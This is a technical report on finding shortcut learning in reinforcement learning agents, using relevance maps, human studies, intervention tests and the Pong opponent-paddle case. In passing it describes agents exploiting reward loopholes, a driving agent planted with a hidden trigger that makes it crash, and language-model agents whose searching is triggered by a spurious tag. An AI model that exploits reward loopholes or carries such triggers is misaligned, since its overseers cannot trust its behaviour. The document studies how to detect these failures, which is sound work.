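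This behaviour exploits a loophole in the game, although Lapuschkin and colleagues discuss it alongside the source tag as a kind of cheating. The scoring elements that the agent tracked do produce points, and it didn't need the flippers. The relevance maps helped by showing that the agent ignored the flippers, which is hard to notice by watching a few games. The remedy would be to change the tilt rule or the reward, since making the agent look at the flippers would only lower its score.

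SpRAy gave less striking results on games. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied it to about 95 seconds of play in each of Breakout and Video Pinball, and the groups of maps largely matched the stages of the game. In Breakout, one group came from the period when the wall was mostly intact, and another from the end, when the ball was bouncing above it. With agents, a distinct group may therefore reflect only a stage of play. An investigator cannot confirm this from one recorded session, and should check whether the group reappears in other games and whether the agent uses the same objects there.

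### Following relevance through training

Relevance can also show when an agent begins to use an object. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six Breakout agents, saved each network 200 times during training, and ran every saved version on the same recorded frames. They measured the relative relevance of each object:

r = (relevance on object / total relevance) × (area of frame / area of object)

A value of 1 means that the object's pixels are as relevant as the average pixel. The ball became relevant first, before the agents could play even moderately well, and the paddle followed a few epochs later (an epoch was 100,000 training updates). After about 40 epochs, relevance began to shift to the tunnels that the agents dug through the sides of the wall, and this shift levelled off around epoch 80. Sending the ball through a tunnel lets it bounce above the wall and score quickly. Human players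 do the same, so the tunnel is neither a spurious cue nor a loophole.

The agents did have a different weakness. If an agent lost the ball late in a game while its paddle was away from the centre, it could keep choosing to move right and never launch a new ball. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training on nearly cleared screens. The weakness would have been easy to miss, because the agents acted randomly 10% of the time and a random action could restart the game.

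The measured shift towards tunnels depends on the method. When Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the analysis with gradients, the tunnels received no weight at any point in training. The two methods measure different things, so the gradient result doesn't refute the LRP result, but it is a reason to use more than one method in such an analysis.

### Attention profiles

Beylier and colleagues extend this approach to other games, training algorithms and kinds of input. They call an object's share of the relevance "attention", and the list of shares an attention profile. Their calculation for object o is

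h(o) = (1/N) · Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(x)

where x runs over N inputs and k over the neurons that account for at least 90% of the relevance in the last hidden layer. Rₖ(x) is the relevance of neuron k to the output, and Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(x) is the amount that reaches the object's pixels when a separate backward pass starts with a relevance of 1 at that neuron. Suppose neuron A has relevance 6 and passes half to the ball and half to the paddle, while neuron B has relevance 3 and passes everything to the ball. The ball gets 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 = 6 and the paddle gets 3, so their shares are two thirds and one third. Leaving out the least relevant neurons saves time and reduces noise, but it would drop a cue that acts only through them.

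Every saved version of an agent processes the same 50 inputs, so a change in the profile must come from the network's weights. The inputs have some variety because they come from the play of both trained and untrained agents. But each input must show every labelled object with no overlaps, which excludes moments such as when the ball has left the screen.

Unlike Lapuschkin and colleagues' measure, h does not correct for area, so an object can have a large share partly because it is large. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in Pong, the ball's share was higher even before training. Comparing the same object across agents is therefore safer than comparing two objects within one agent.

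Attention profiles also require someone to list the objects in advance. An unnoticed source tag would count as background and not appear in the profile. SpRAy is therefore better for finding unexpected cues, while profiles are better for measuring a cue that someone already suspects.

### Bricks, a second ball and moving buttons

Beylier and colleagues first compared PPO, DQN, A2C and QR-DQN on Atari games, with ten agents for each algorithm. A2C, like PPO, learns only from current play, and QR-DQN is a version of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns. In Breakout, DQN and QR-DQN agents ended up with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO agents.

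The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all of their score, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels, and this had no measurable effect on any of the agents. QR-DQN's failure is more informative than DQN's because it could not have been predicted from ordinary scores. QR-DQN had reached roughly 400, about the same as A2C and PPO, whereas DQN had reached only about 200.

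The bricks are a legitimate cue because the player scores by hitting them. These agents' fault was depending on the bricks' exact appearance. The attention profile showed that the agents attended to the bricks, but such a profile can't separate an object's colour from its position, so the problem was revealed by recolouring the bricks.

The amount of stored play the agents learned from was part of the cause. With large stores of 100,000 or a million experiences, attention to the bricks rose to about 60%, while with small ones it stayed nearer 25%. DQN agents with small stores also coped better with recoloured bricks, though the effect was weaker for QR-DQN. In the maze experiments by Suau and colleagues, however, a large store protected DQN from a shortcut, so neither large nor small stores are safe in general.

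The second experiment used three versions of Pong to study the effect of the reward. The original version had one ball. The "distractor" version added a second ball that did not affect the reward, and in the "dual" version the agent gained a point for hitting the second ball and lost one for missing it. Agents in the dual version gave most of their attention to the second ball. Agents in the distractor version gave most of theirs to the first, but still gave some to the worthless second ball.

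To see whether this affected behaviour, the researchers gave 20 agents per version 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the balls. Agents usually went for the ball that had received more attention, and the distractor agents sometimes went for the worthless one. Swapping the colours of the balls and retraining did not change the pattern of attention. Both balls start in the middle and move in the same horizontal direction but opposite vertical directions, so at first the height of one reveals the height of the other. This may explain why agents attended to the worthless ball, but the trials did not test it.

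In the third experiment, PPO agents controlled a simulated arm with 26 muscles. A screen showed a colour, and the arm had to press the matching one of four buttons. The agents received images and proprioception (information about the arm's joints and muscles), and gave more attention to proprioception. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were, so they trained another group with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 cm.

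These agents gave significantly more attention to the buttons (p = 0.009, ten agents per group), but they still performed poorly on this harder task. Their average score was −4.5, compared with 76.4 for the agents with fixed buttons. The evidence for the shift in attention is weaker than in the Atari experiment, because a repeat with gradients showed a shift in the same direction but was statistically inconclusive.

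The comparison shows that training conditions affect what information an agent uses. Finding out whether the original agents would miss a button that had moved would require testing them with moved buttons. Relying on remembered positions does no harm if the buttons never move, and Beylier and colleagues also note that relying on proprioception is not bad in itself.

### Whether people can spot a flawed agent

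People still have to interpret all of these summaries, and several studies have tested how well they do this. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson and colleagues (2021) asked 60 people who were not machine learning experts to compare two agents playing Space Invaders. One agent could not see its own ship, but its average score was almost the same as the normal agent's.

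Participants watched each agent play a game and said which one they thought was faulty. They then studied 20 screenshots, each paired with a counterfactual, which is a similar screen on which the agent would act differently. The changes were highlighted. Half of the participants saw counterfactuals generated by a neural network, and the other half saw the most similar real frames from a collection of 25 million. Finally, participants saw a tally of the objects they thought each agent was using, and answered again.

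| Type of counterfactual | Found the faulty agent before | Found the faulty agent after | Also identified the fault after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated screens | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Similar real frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Nobody had identified the specific fault from the videos, and someone guessing both answers would be right 12.5% of the time. The fall from 63% to 47% could be due to chance, but the real frames clearly didn't help. They often differed from the original in many irrelevant ways. Both groups followed the same procedure, so extra time and the tally alone cannot explain the success of the generated screens.

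This fault was easy to see because the faulty agent's ship never moved in those screens. The agent was ignoring something it needed. An agent that uses a spurious cue as well as the right features would probably be harder to catch, since the cue and the features would both change from screen to screen.

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) set a harder task. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards, so that one pursued ghosts that had turned blue, one pursued power pills and one avoided ghosts. Participants saw five important moments from each agent's play and picked the objects that mattered most to its strategy. People who saw only these moments averaged 0.8 out of 3, those who also saw counterfactuals from Olson and colleagues' method averaged 1.18, and those who saw counterfactuals from GANterfactual-RL instead averaged 1.65.

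The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The study recruited 30 people per group, then excluded seven from the group with the new counterfactuals and none from the group without counterfactuals. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the counterfactuals, which could only apply to people who were given them. The better understanding also showed no practical benefit in the next task, where participants had to choose an agent to score points or to survive and no group did significantly better than the others.

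Heatmaps did worse in an earlier experiment. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2021), Huber, Weitz and colleagues added saliency maps, the general name for such heatmaps, to selected moments of Pac-Man play. Huber and colleagues later reported that the maps helped people no more than the moments alone did. This is the most direct evidence here about relevance maps, and it suggests that showing them to non-experts is not a dependable way to find shortcuts.

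Explanations that cover sequences of actions have not clearly done better. *ACTER* (2024) compared explanations that propose different actions with explanations that only identify the actions responsible for a failure. Non-experts were no better at diagnosing or correcting failures when they saw the alternatives. Every participant had some explanation, so the study does not show whether either kind is better than none.

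The remaining study, *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025), built a driving agent that behaved normally until it was in the second lane and directly above another car on the screen, and then tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students with some training in AI had to find the trigger. Eight could request clips of particular situations, such as driving in a certain lane, while five watched a fixed selection of important moments.

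Four of the eight students who could request clips found the exact trigger, compared with one of the five who watched a fixed selection. The groups are too small for a reliable comparison, but they worked in clearly different ways. Those who could request clips asked for cases with and without the suspected trigger, and six of the eight revised their first ideas. Three of the five who watched the fixed selection gave up the correct answer for a vaguer one. Amitai and colleagues link this to a loss of confidence from being unable to request the cases they needed to check their ideas.

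## Testing whether the agent depends on the cue

Researchers have often drawn conclusions about agents from relevance maps without testing them by changing the suspected cue. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Forty of these tried to explain the agent's behaviour as well as describe where it was focusing. Only three came with further evidence, which is the 7% that Beylier and colleagues cite, and for one of those the evidence was just more maps from more games. Some claims were hardly testable, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

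### Three claims about Atari agents

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which produces a certain behaviour. They tested three such claims with Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter set the game's state directly. The agents used A2C, and the saliency maps came from three methods, one based on gradients, one on blurring and one on hiding whole objects.

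The first claim was that a Breakout agent aims at the tunnel in the brick wall, where the saliency maps were bright. If so, the tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. Shifting the wall to the left made the tunnel less bright and shifting it to the right made the tunnel brighter. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left as well did not restore the pattern. The brightness therefore depended heavily on screen position. This is also a reason to be cautious about the tunnel maps of Lapuschkin and colleagues, although those came from a different kind of agent and a different method. The experiment doesn't settle whether the agent aims at tunnels, because it measured the maps and not where the ball went.

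The second claim concerned Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The score is a plausible spurious cue because Amidar is deterministic. A given score tends to go with a given stage of the game, so the agent might have learned which move to make at which score. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers at similar intervals, fixed it for a whole game, or started it at 3,000 and counted down.

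All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, and the two that put the scores out of order clearly hurt its performance. The saliency of the score hardly changed, and its correlation with the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27 across the tests. The agent depended on the display, as the maps suggested, but the maps could not be used to tell which changes would do harm.

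The third claim, which had seemed obvious from the saliency maps, was that the agent attends to nearby enemies in order to avoid them. Across 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's saliency and its distance was weak at best, and it almost vanished when the researchers moved the enemies. Recording saliency and distance, without moving any enemies, would have been enough to cast doubt on the claim.

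### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In all three tests, the researchers already suspected a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined how useful explanations are without such a suspicion. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a signal (a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images the model had put in other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the signal's class. They called a model spurious if its predictions switched more than 85% of the time, and required a normal model to stay below 10% for all three signals.

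Four gradient-based methods highlighted the tag when it was in the image and the model relied on it, but they also highlighted it in normal models. The researchers measured how similar the normal models' maps were to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, on a scale where two random images score below 0.1 and the researchers call scores above 0.75 high. A map can therefore highlight an unfamiliar object even though the model would make the same prediction without it. The methods were poor at showing any reliance on the blur. LRP was not among the four methods, so its false alarm rate remains unknown.

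Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants knew that the model might rely on spurious signals, and others did not. The table shows their median ratings of spurious models.

| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
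|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people less enthusiastic about flawed models, but people rejected the models only if they had been warned and saw the importance of named concepts, such as the tag itself.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the explanations do contain the information, but people can't see it. They trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on images of simple shapes, and trained another network to tell the two kinds apart by their explanations. Given a single heatmap from a model it had never seen, this network was right 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the signal, compared with 50% for guessing. They also criticise the earlier study's similarity scores because these fail to show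 that a purely random explanation contains no information.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cardozo and colleagues needed dozens of models already labelled as spurious or normal, which someone with a single puzzling agent doesn't have. In practice, a person still has to propose a cue that the agent may depend on, and should then choose states that contain the cue and explain the action it would favour.

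### Running an intervention test

An intervention test has four steps.

1. State what the agent would do if it relied on the cue, and what it would do if it didn't. "The agent uses the score display to tell how far it has got, so scrambling the display will make it take wrong turns" is specific enough to be wrong.
2. Change only that cue. Hiding an object tests whether the agent needs it at all, recolouring tests its appearance, moving it tests its position, and freezing it tests its motion. Decorrelating it, for instance by showing random scores, keeps the cue on the screen but breaks its link with the right action.
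3. As a control, change something of similar size that nobody suspects, as Beylier and colleagues did when they recoloured the score display and a wall as well as the bricks.
4. Run many episodes with several agents trained from different random seeds, since one agent may have picked up a cue that another ignored. Compare the change in return with the change under the control.

Returns differ in scale between games, so the comparison needs a normalised measure. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, use

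change = [(M_mod − R_mod) − (M_orig − R_orig)] / |M_orig − R_orig|

where M is the agent's average score and R is the score of an agent that plays at random, in the original and the modified game. A result of 0 means no change, and −1 means that the agent has lost its whole lead over random play. In Boxing, for example, a PPO agent fell from 99 to −1 when its boxer turned red. Random play scored 1.5 before and 1.06 after, so the change is (−2.06 − 97.5) / 97.5, or −102%. Subtracting the random score matters most in games where even random play earns points, or where an easier version raises everybody's score.

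It helps to record the agent's actions as well as its return, because a shortcut can change what the agent does without lowering its return. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear example in language models trained with reinforcement learning to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. During training, every factual question carried a tag that looked like a label from a web index, and no mathematical question did. On simple mathematical problems, which need no search, the agent searched 40.1% of the time with the tag and 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so a test that looked only at final answers would have found almost no effect.

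### Reliance or unfamiliar input

The main difficulty is that changing a cue also makes the input unfamiliar. If an agent plays badly after an object disappears, it may have relied on the object, or it may play badly because the screen is unlike any it saw in training.

This effect can be large in image classifiers. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that blacking out parts of a picture pushes predictions towards unrelated classes and interferes with the model's use of what is still visible. In an example reproduced in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a standard convolutional network classifies a photograph of a flatworm with patches missing as "crossword", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", whichever patches are removed, apparently because the pattern of holes resembles those things. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of separate patches,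 are affected much less because one can drop the patches instead of painting over them, but most Atari agents use convolutional networks.

One way to reduce the problem is to change the game's state and have the game render the new screen. Atrey and colleagues distinguish this from distortions, which change pixels without changing the game's state and can produce images the game never would. But changing the state can also affect more than intended. For example, moving the player changes its distance from everything else. Atrey and colleagues call a change with such side effects a "fat-hand" intervention.

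A better test gives the cue a familiar but misleading value, so the agent has seen each part of the screen before and only the combination is new. The prediction is also more specific, because an agent that relies on the cue should follow it to the wrong place, as Hans did when he tapped to 20. An agent that is only confused has no reason to err in that direction.

The most direct check is to compare the agent with a second one trained without the link between the cue and the right action. Both agents get the same altered input, so if its strangeness alone caused the reaction, both should react. Yang and colleagues ran this control by adding the web-index tag to mathematical questions. The table gives the resulting increase in needless searches, in percentage points.

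| Agent | Simple problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Trained without the tag | +1.4 | −0.3 |
| Trained with the tag on factual questions | +39.2 | +19.9 |

The tag was new to the first two agents and had almost no effect on them, so its novelty cannot explain the result in the third row. Of the experiments described here, this one gives the clearest evidence that an agent relies on the cue. It requires a second training run without the link, which is easy to arrange when the researchers added the cue themselves but harder when the cue is part of the game.

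The same study shows why a negative result for one cue is weak evidence about others. Attaching code-like tags to the mathematical questions in training led to hardly any needless use of Python on factual questions from the same source. The agent had barely improved at mathematics during training, and Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use the tool well. If they are right, an agent that passes an intervention test halfway through training might fail it later.

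### Simplified Atari games

The largest set of intervention tests on game-playing agents uses HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on Atari games. Blüml and colleagues created it by overwriting values in memory while the games run. Most variations make a game easier, or at least no harder, for a person, because an agent that fails on a harder game may simply lack the skill. Failure on an easier game suggests that the agent never learned the game in the intended way.

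They tested six kinds of agent that play from pixels: DQN, three DQN variants, PPO, and IMPALA, which has a more complex network and gathers experience from many copies of a game at once. They also tested several object-centric agents, which receive either a list of the objects on the screen and their properties or an image with everything except the objects masked out. All the agents had trained only on the original games. The main comparison covers 17 games and 32 variations (the text gives 30 variations in one place), with 30 episodes for each game and agent.

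The researchers also recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with one variation each. Of the 160 who completed the study, 128 remained after exclusions, though one passage gives the number as 134. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played its variation for 15. The table shows some of the average scores before and after the change.

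| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player's boxer turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
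| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Bowling: only two pins | 67 → 80 | 45 → 62 | 110 → 192 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games, and did slightly worse on Bank Heist and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man. Every kind of agent did worse over the full set of variations. IMPALA was the most robust of the pixel agents, and its average on the modified games stayed above that of expert human players, but it lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

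The published scores give ten large drops only if Bowling counts as one of them, which is misleading because IMPALA's score there rose from 45 on the original game to 62 on the variation. Random play scored 63 and 90, so IMPALA was below random play both times and fell further behind. The formula converts this to a 57% drop. A fairer count would be nine large drops out of 15, which is still a lot.

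Object-centric agents did better, especially after colour changes. PPO agents that received only masks marking where the objects were scored 259 in the original Breakout and 256 when the paddle and ball turned red. The most robust agents, SCoBots, use decision trees over object properties. Their performance fell by about 20% overall, and by less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. But most gameplay changes still caused large drops in every object-centric design, and none of them scored any points in Kangaroo without the monkeys.

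### What a drop on an easier game proves

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. Shortcuts probably explain some of these failures, but a game that is easier for a person can still pose a problem that the agent never had to solve.

Kangaroo is the clearest example. The player is a mother kangaroo who earns points by punching monkeys, picking fruit and reaching her baby. Blüml and colleagues note that agents prefer killing enemies to rescuing the baby. An agent that earned all its points from monkeys will score nothing once they are removed, but the monkeys were not a spurious cue, because punching them was rewarded. The boat-racing agent had the same fault, and the remedy is to change the reward. Removing the enemies from Seaquest, a submarine game in which shooting them earns points, has a similar problem.

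The red boxer was unfamiliar input. The agent had only ever controlled a boxer of one colour, and it could reliably use that colour to identify its own boxer. Losing the match shows that the agent depended on the colour, which makes it brittle. Whether that counts as a shortcut depends on whether the designers meant colour to be irrelevant. Results can also differ between recolourings. DQN's performance in Breakout nearly collapsed when Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks, but turning every brick red did not lower its score (123 before, 144 after).

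In Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, the effect of stopping the cars depended on where they stopped and differed between agents. PPO's score fell from 31 to 8 when the cars stopped, but rose to 39, its best result, in a second version named for cars stopped at the edge. IMPALA's score fell to 11 in that second version. Testing only the first version could easily have led to the wrong conclusion that PPO needs moving traffic.

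The human comparison has weaknesses too. People always played the variation last, after nearly half an hour of practice, and they are told on a sample instruction page that all the cars have stopped. They were also beginners with much room to improve, while the agents were often close to the highest possible score. The new Ms. Pac-Man maze isn't a simplification by the study's own definition, because people did worse in it.

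The agents still play the modified games badly, and the study is strong evidence that a high score on the original game is a poor predictor of performance after a small change. But to show that a shortcut caused a particular drop in score, researchers need a variation that breaks a single correlation and leaves the rest of the game, including its sources of points, unchanged. HackAtari has at least one good candidate, a version of Pong in which the opponent stops moving while the ball approaches the agent.

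### Searching critical states automatically

In *ReCCoVER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) try to automate part of this work for agents whose input is a short list of features. Their method looks for decisions that rely on a spurious correlation and also deals with a further ambiguity, that a change may have made the task impossible.

The method first picks out critical states, where the agent expects at least as much reward as in any state it could reach in one step. These are typically moments just before it completes a task. In each critical state, the method changes the value of a single feature and keeps the altered state only if the agent has rarely or never encountered it. The novelty of a state is 1/√n, where n is the number of times it occurred in recorded play, or 1 if it never occurred. Gajcin and Dusparic require a novelty above 0.9, so a state qualifies only if it occurred at most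 once, since two occurrences give a novelty of 0.71.

The agent then plays a few steps from the altered state, as do other policies trained with some of the features missing. If every policy fails, the task may have become impossible. If the agent fails but a policy that ignores some feature does much better, the method flags the state and lists the features that policy used.

In the first test, a taxi had to collect a passenger and drop them at the right place. The researchers added a description of the passenger that usually went with a particular destination. They deliberately trained a flawed policy by scrambling the destination, so that the policy learned to rely on the description. The method found 16 critical states, tried about nine alterations in each, and flagged exactly the four drop-off points. It did not flag the pick-up points, where the destination doesn't matter yet.

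In the second test, a car waits at a traffic light behind another car. The flawed policy copied the car in front and ignored the light. The method flagged one of two critical states, the one at the light, where the policy drove through on red if the other car did. A policy that ignored the other car stopped correctly there, but it couldn't drive the whole route because it needed to see the other car to avoid hitting it. The same feature can be a spurious cue in one state and essential in another, so anyone who labels a feature spurious should specify the states where that label applies.

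Gajcin and Dusparic describe the work as exploratory. They planted both shortcuts themselves and chose by hand which combinations of features to try, four for the taxi and three for the car. A complete search over n features would involve 2ⁿ combinations, so the method could not work on raw pixels without first reducing them to objects. The trials lasted only three steps for the taxi and one for the car, which is enough when a mistake brings an immediate penalty. They would be too short for Suau's corridor agent. If placed beside the door without the key, it would have to walk to the other end and back before a better policy earned any reward.

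## A worked case: the opponent's paddle in Pong

Trained Pong agents really do use the opponent's paddle as a stand-in for the ball, which this report has so far treated as an invented example. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found this by building agents whose decisions a person can read. They tested the suspicion on altered versions of the game, then trained new agents that had no information about the opponent.

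In Pong, each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the first to 21 points wins. An agent's score is its own points minus its opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21.

### An agent that people can read

A concept bottleneck model translates its input into a short list of concepts that people understand, then decides from that list alone. Researchers developed the idea for image classifiers, where the concepts describe single objects. Delfosse and colleagues adapted it to agents, which also need to know how objects relate. They call these agents Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots) and build them in four steps.

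1. Extract the objects on the screen. Each comes with its type, size, colour, orientation, and current and previous position. In these experiments, a tool called OCAtari read this information from the game's memory almost without error.
2. Compute relations with a fixed set of functions, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. Train a small neural network, with two layers of 64 neurons, to choose actions from these numbers. Delfosse and colleagues used PPO and 20 million frames of play.
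4. Distil the network into a decision tree, which means fitting a tree that imitates the network's choices.

A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one number with a threshold. In the game Skiing, the tree chose "right" in one state because the skier was more than 15 pixels horizontally from the left flag. The relations matter because a tree cannot easily subtract one position from another. Without the relations, the trees did worse on six of nine games, while agents that kept the neural network did clearly worse on only one.

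### The distance between the paddles

In Pong, the tree chose its action from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle towards the height of the ball, with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, was 99.6%, and the Spearman correlation, which compares only their rank order, was 99.5%.

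Let p be the height of the agent's paddle, b the height of the ball and e the height of the opponent's paddle. Then

p − e = (p − b) − (e − b)

While the opponent keeps up with the ball, e − b is small, so the agent's distance to the opponent's paddle nearly equals its distance to the ball. Following either distance leads to the same move unless the agent is already nearly level with the ball. But if the opponent stops at height 60 and the ball arrives at height 150, an agent that matches the opponent's height misses by 90 pixels, and its paddle is only 16 pixels tall.

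The correlation between the opponent's paddle and the ball explains why the shortcut works, but not why an agent would prefer the paddle. Delfosse and colleagues point out that the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide. They did not test this by training agents with a steady ball. Their SCoBots also received positions from the game's memory rather than from the screen image, so it is unclear how much the flicker affected them.

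An earlier experiment gives the explanation some support. Neuwirth and Riley (2021), in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, had already come across the problem while building a Pong exhibit, though Delfosse and colleagues describe it as previously unknown. Their agents often beat a programmed opponent that always tracked the ball, but did no better than random play against a human or a program that moved at random whenever the ball was heading away from it. Neuwirth and Riley suspected that the agents were using the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of where the ball was.

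They then made the ball 6 pixels wide instead of 2, in case agents relied on the paddle because the ball was hard to see. The resulting agent outperformed all their other agents and could compete with a human. But it is unclear from the description which programmed opponent this agent trained against, so the ball's size may not have been the only difference.

The tree is also limited as evidence, because it shows exactly how it chooses its own actions but not how the network it imitates does. The two distances nearly always lead to the same action, so the tree could use the distance to the opponent even if the network used the distance to the ball. The tree is even weaker evidence about agents that play from pixels. To find out what those agents use, an investigator has to break the correlation between the opponent's position and the ball's.

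### Why the heatmaps looked sensible

Delfosse and colleagues also produced heatmaps for pixel-based agents trained with PPO and DQN. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, the only three things that move. Anyone who knows the game would expect a good player to watch all three, since the opponent's position shows where to aim.

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that such maps may be unfaithful to the agent's reasoning or too coarse to reveal it. The second criticism fits this case better, since the maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important but could not show how the agent used it. The tree showed which action the agent took based on the distance between the paddles. That distance has little to do with aiming, so the tree gave a reason for suspicion that the heatmaps had not.

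### Hiding and freezing the opponent

Delfosse and colleagues tested the suspicion with two altered games. In the first, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. *HackAtari* (2024) defines the second, LazyEnemy, as a game in which the opponent returns the ball and then stays still until the agent hits the ball. According to Blüml and colleagues, the software does this by overwriting the opponent's height in the game's memory with its previous value whenever the ball is moving towards the agent.

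With the opponent hidden, both the pixel-based agents and the original SCoBots fell to the level of random play, which scores about −20.7. The pixel-based agents could no longer return the ball, although the ball was still on the screen. This shows that they needed the opponent's paddle, but removing it also made the screen unfamiliar. SCoBots have a similar problem, because a tree that uses the distance between the paddles has no proper value for it when one paddle is missing.

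Freezing the opponent is a better test because it keeps every object on the screen and breaks only the link between the paddle and the ball. It should also make the game easier, since the opponent starts moving late. Blüml and colleagues ran this test on a wider range of agents, all trained on ordinary Pong. C51, i-DQN and M-DQN are variants of DQN, and the two mask agents are object-centric.

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent frozen while the ball approaches |
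|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| PPO with object masks | 18 | 12 |
| PPO with binary masks | 19 | 12 |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |

Five of the six agents that play from ordinary pixels went from winning to losing heavily. Most of them still did somewhat better than random play, since a score of −15 means losing by about 21 to 6. People did slightly better against the frozen opponent, so the change did not make the game harder for them.

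IMPALA's small drop could be due to chance, because the uncertainty ranges for its two scores overlap. Its result suggests that an agent can learn Pong from pixels without depending much on the opponent's paddle, although IMPALA was also weaker than most of the other agents in the ordinary game. The mask agents could also see the opponent, and they lost some of their lead but kept winning, so an agent with access to the cue does not have to depend on it.

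These scores do not show where the agents moved their paddles. Recording the paddles' positions at each missed ball would show whether the agents had followed the opponent to the height where it stopped.

### Taking the opponent away

To correct the fault, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new SCoBots on the remaining objects. The new agents averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for SCoBots that had information about the opponent and 16.4 for the pixel-based PPO agent. Each figure averages three training runs, and the differences are smaller than the variation within each group. The new agents also played competently when the opponent was hidden.

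The new agents were bound to pass the hidden-opponent test, because they never receive the opponent's position and the invisible opponent plays exactly as before. The 17.5 result is more informative, because it shows that an agent can learn to beat this opponent without knowing where it is. Delfosse and colleagues explain that steep shots are enough, since the opponent struggles to reach them.

The comparison between 17.2 and 17.5 does not isolate the effect of removing the opponent either. The corrected agents also lost other information that the researchers considered unnecessary, including colours, orientation and several relations, along with two redundant actions. These other changes might have raised the score while removing the opponent lowered it. Training one group of agents without the opponent but with everything else intact would separate the two effects.

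### A reward for staying near the ball

Delfosse and colleagues also tried leaving the opponent in the input and adding a reward for keeping the agent's paddle close to the ball's height. They introduced this mainly because points are rare early in training. To score, an agent usually has to hit the ball with the outer 3 pixels at either end of its paddle. The ball can arrive anywhere in a range of 156 pixels, and the opponent still returns about 22% of such shots. The chance of a winning shot is therefore roughly

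(6 / 156) × 0.78 ≈ 0.03

or one in 33. At about 60 steps per attempt, a random agent should score once every 2,000 steps, which is close to the measured figure of 2,230. With the extra reward, an agent at the start of training made a winning shot about every 820 steps.

Delfosse and colleagues add that these agents mastered the game without relying on the opponent, but they give no scores with the opponent hidden or frozen. Such scores are needed to check this because an agent that follows the opponent's paddle also stays close to the ball, so it would collect nearly all of the extra reward while still using the shortcut. The reward favors following the ball over following the paddle only when the opponent lags behind the ball.

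### What deleting an input can guarantee

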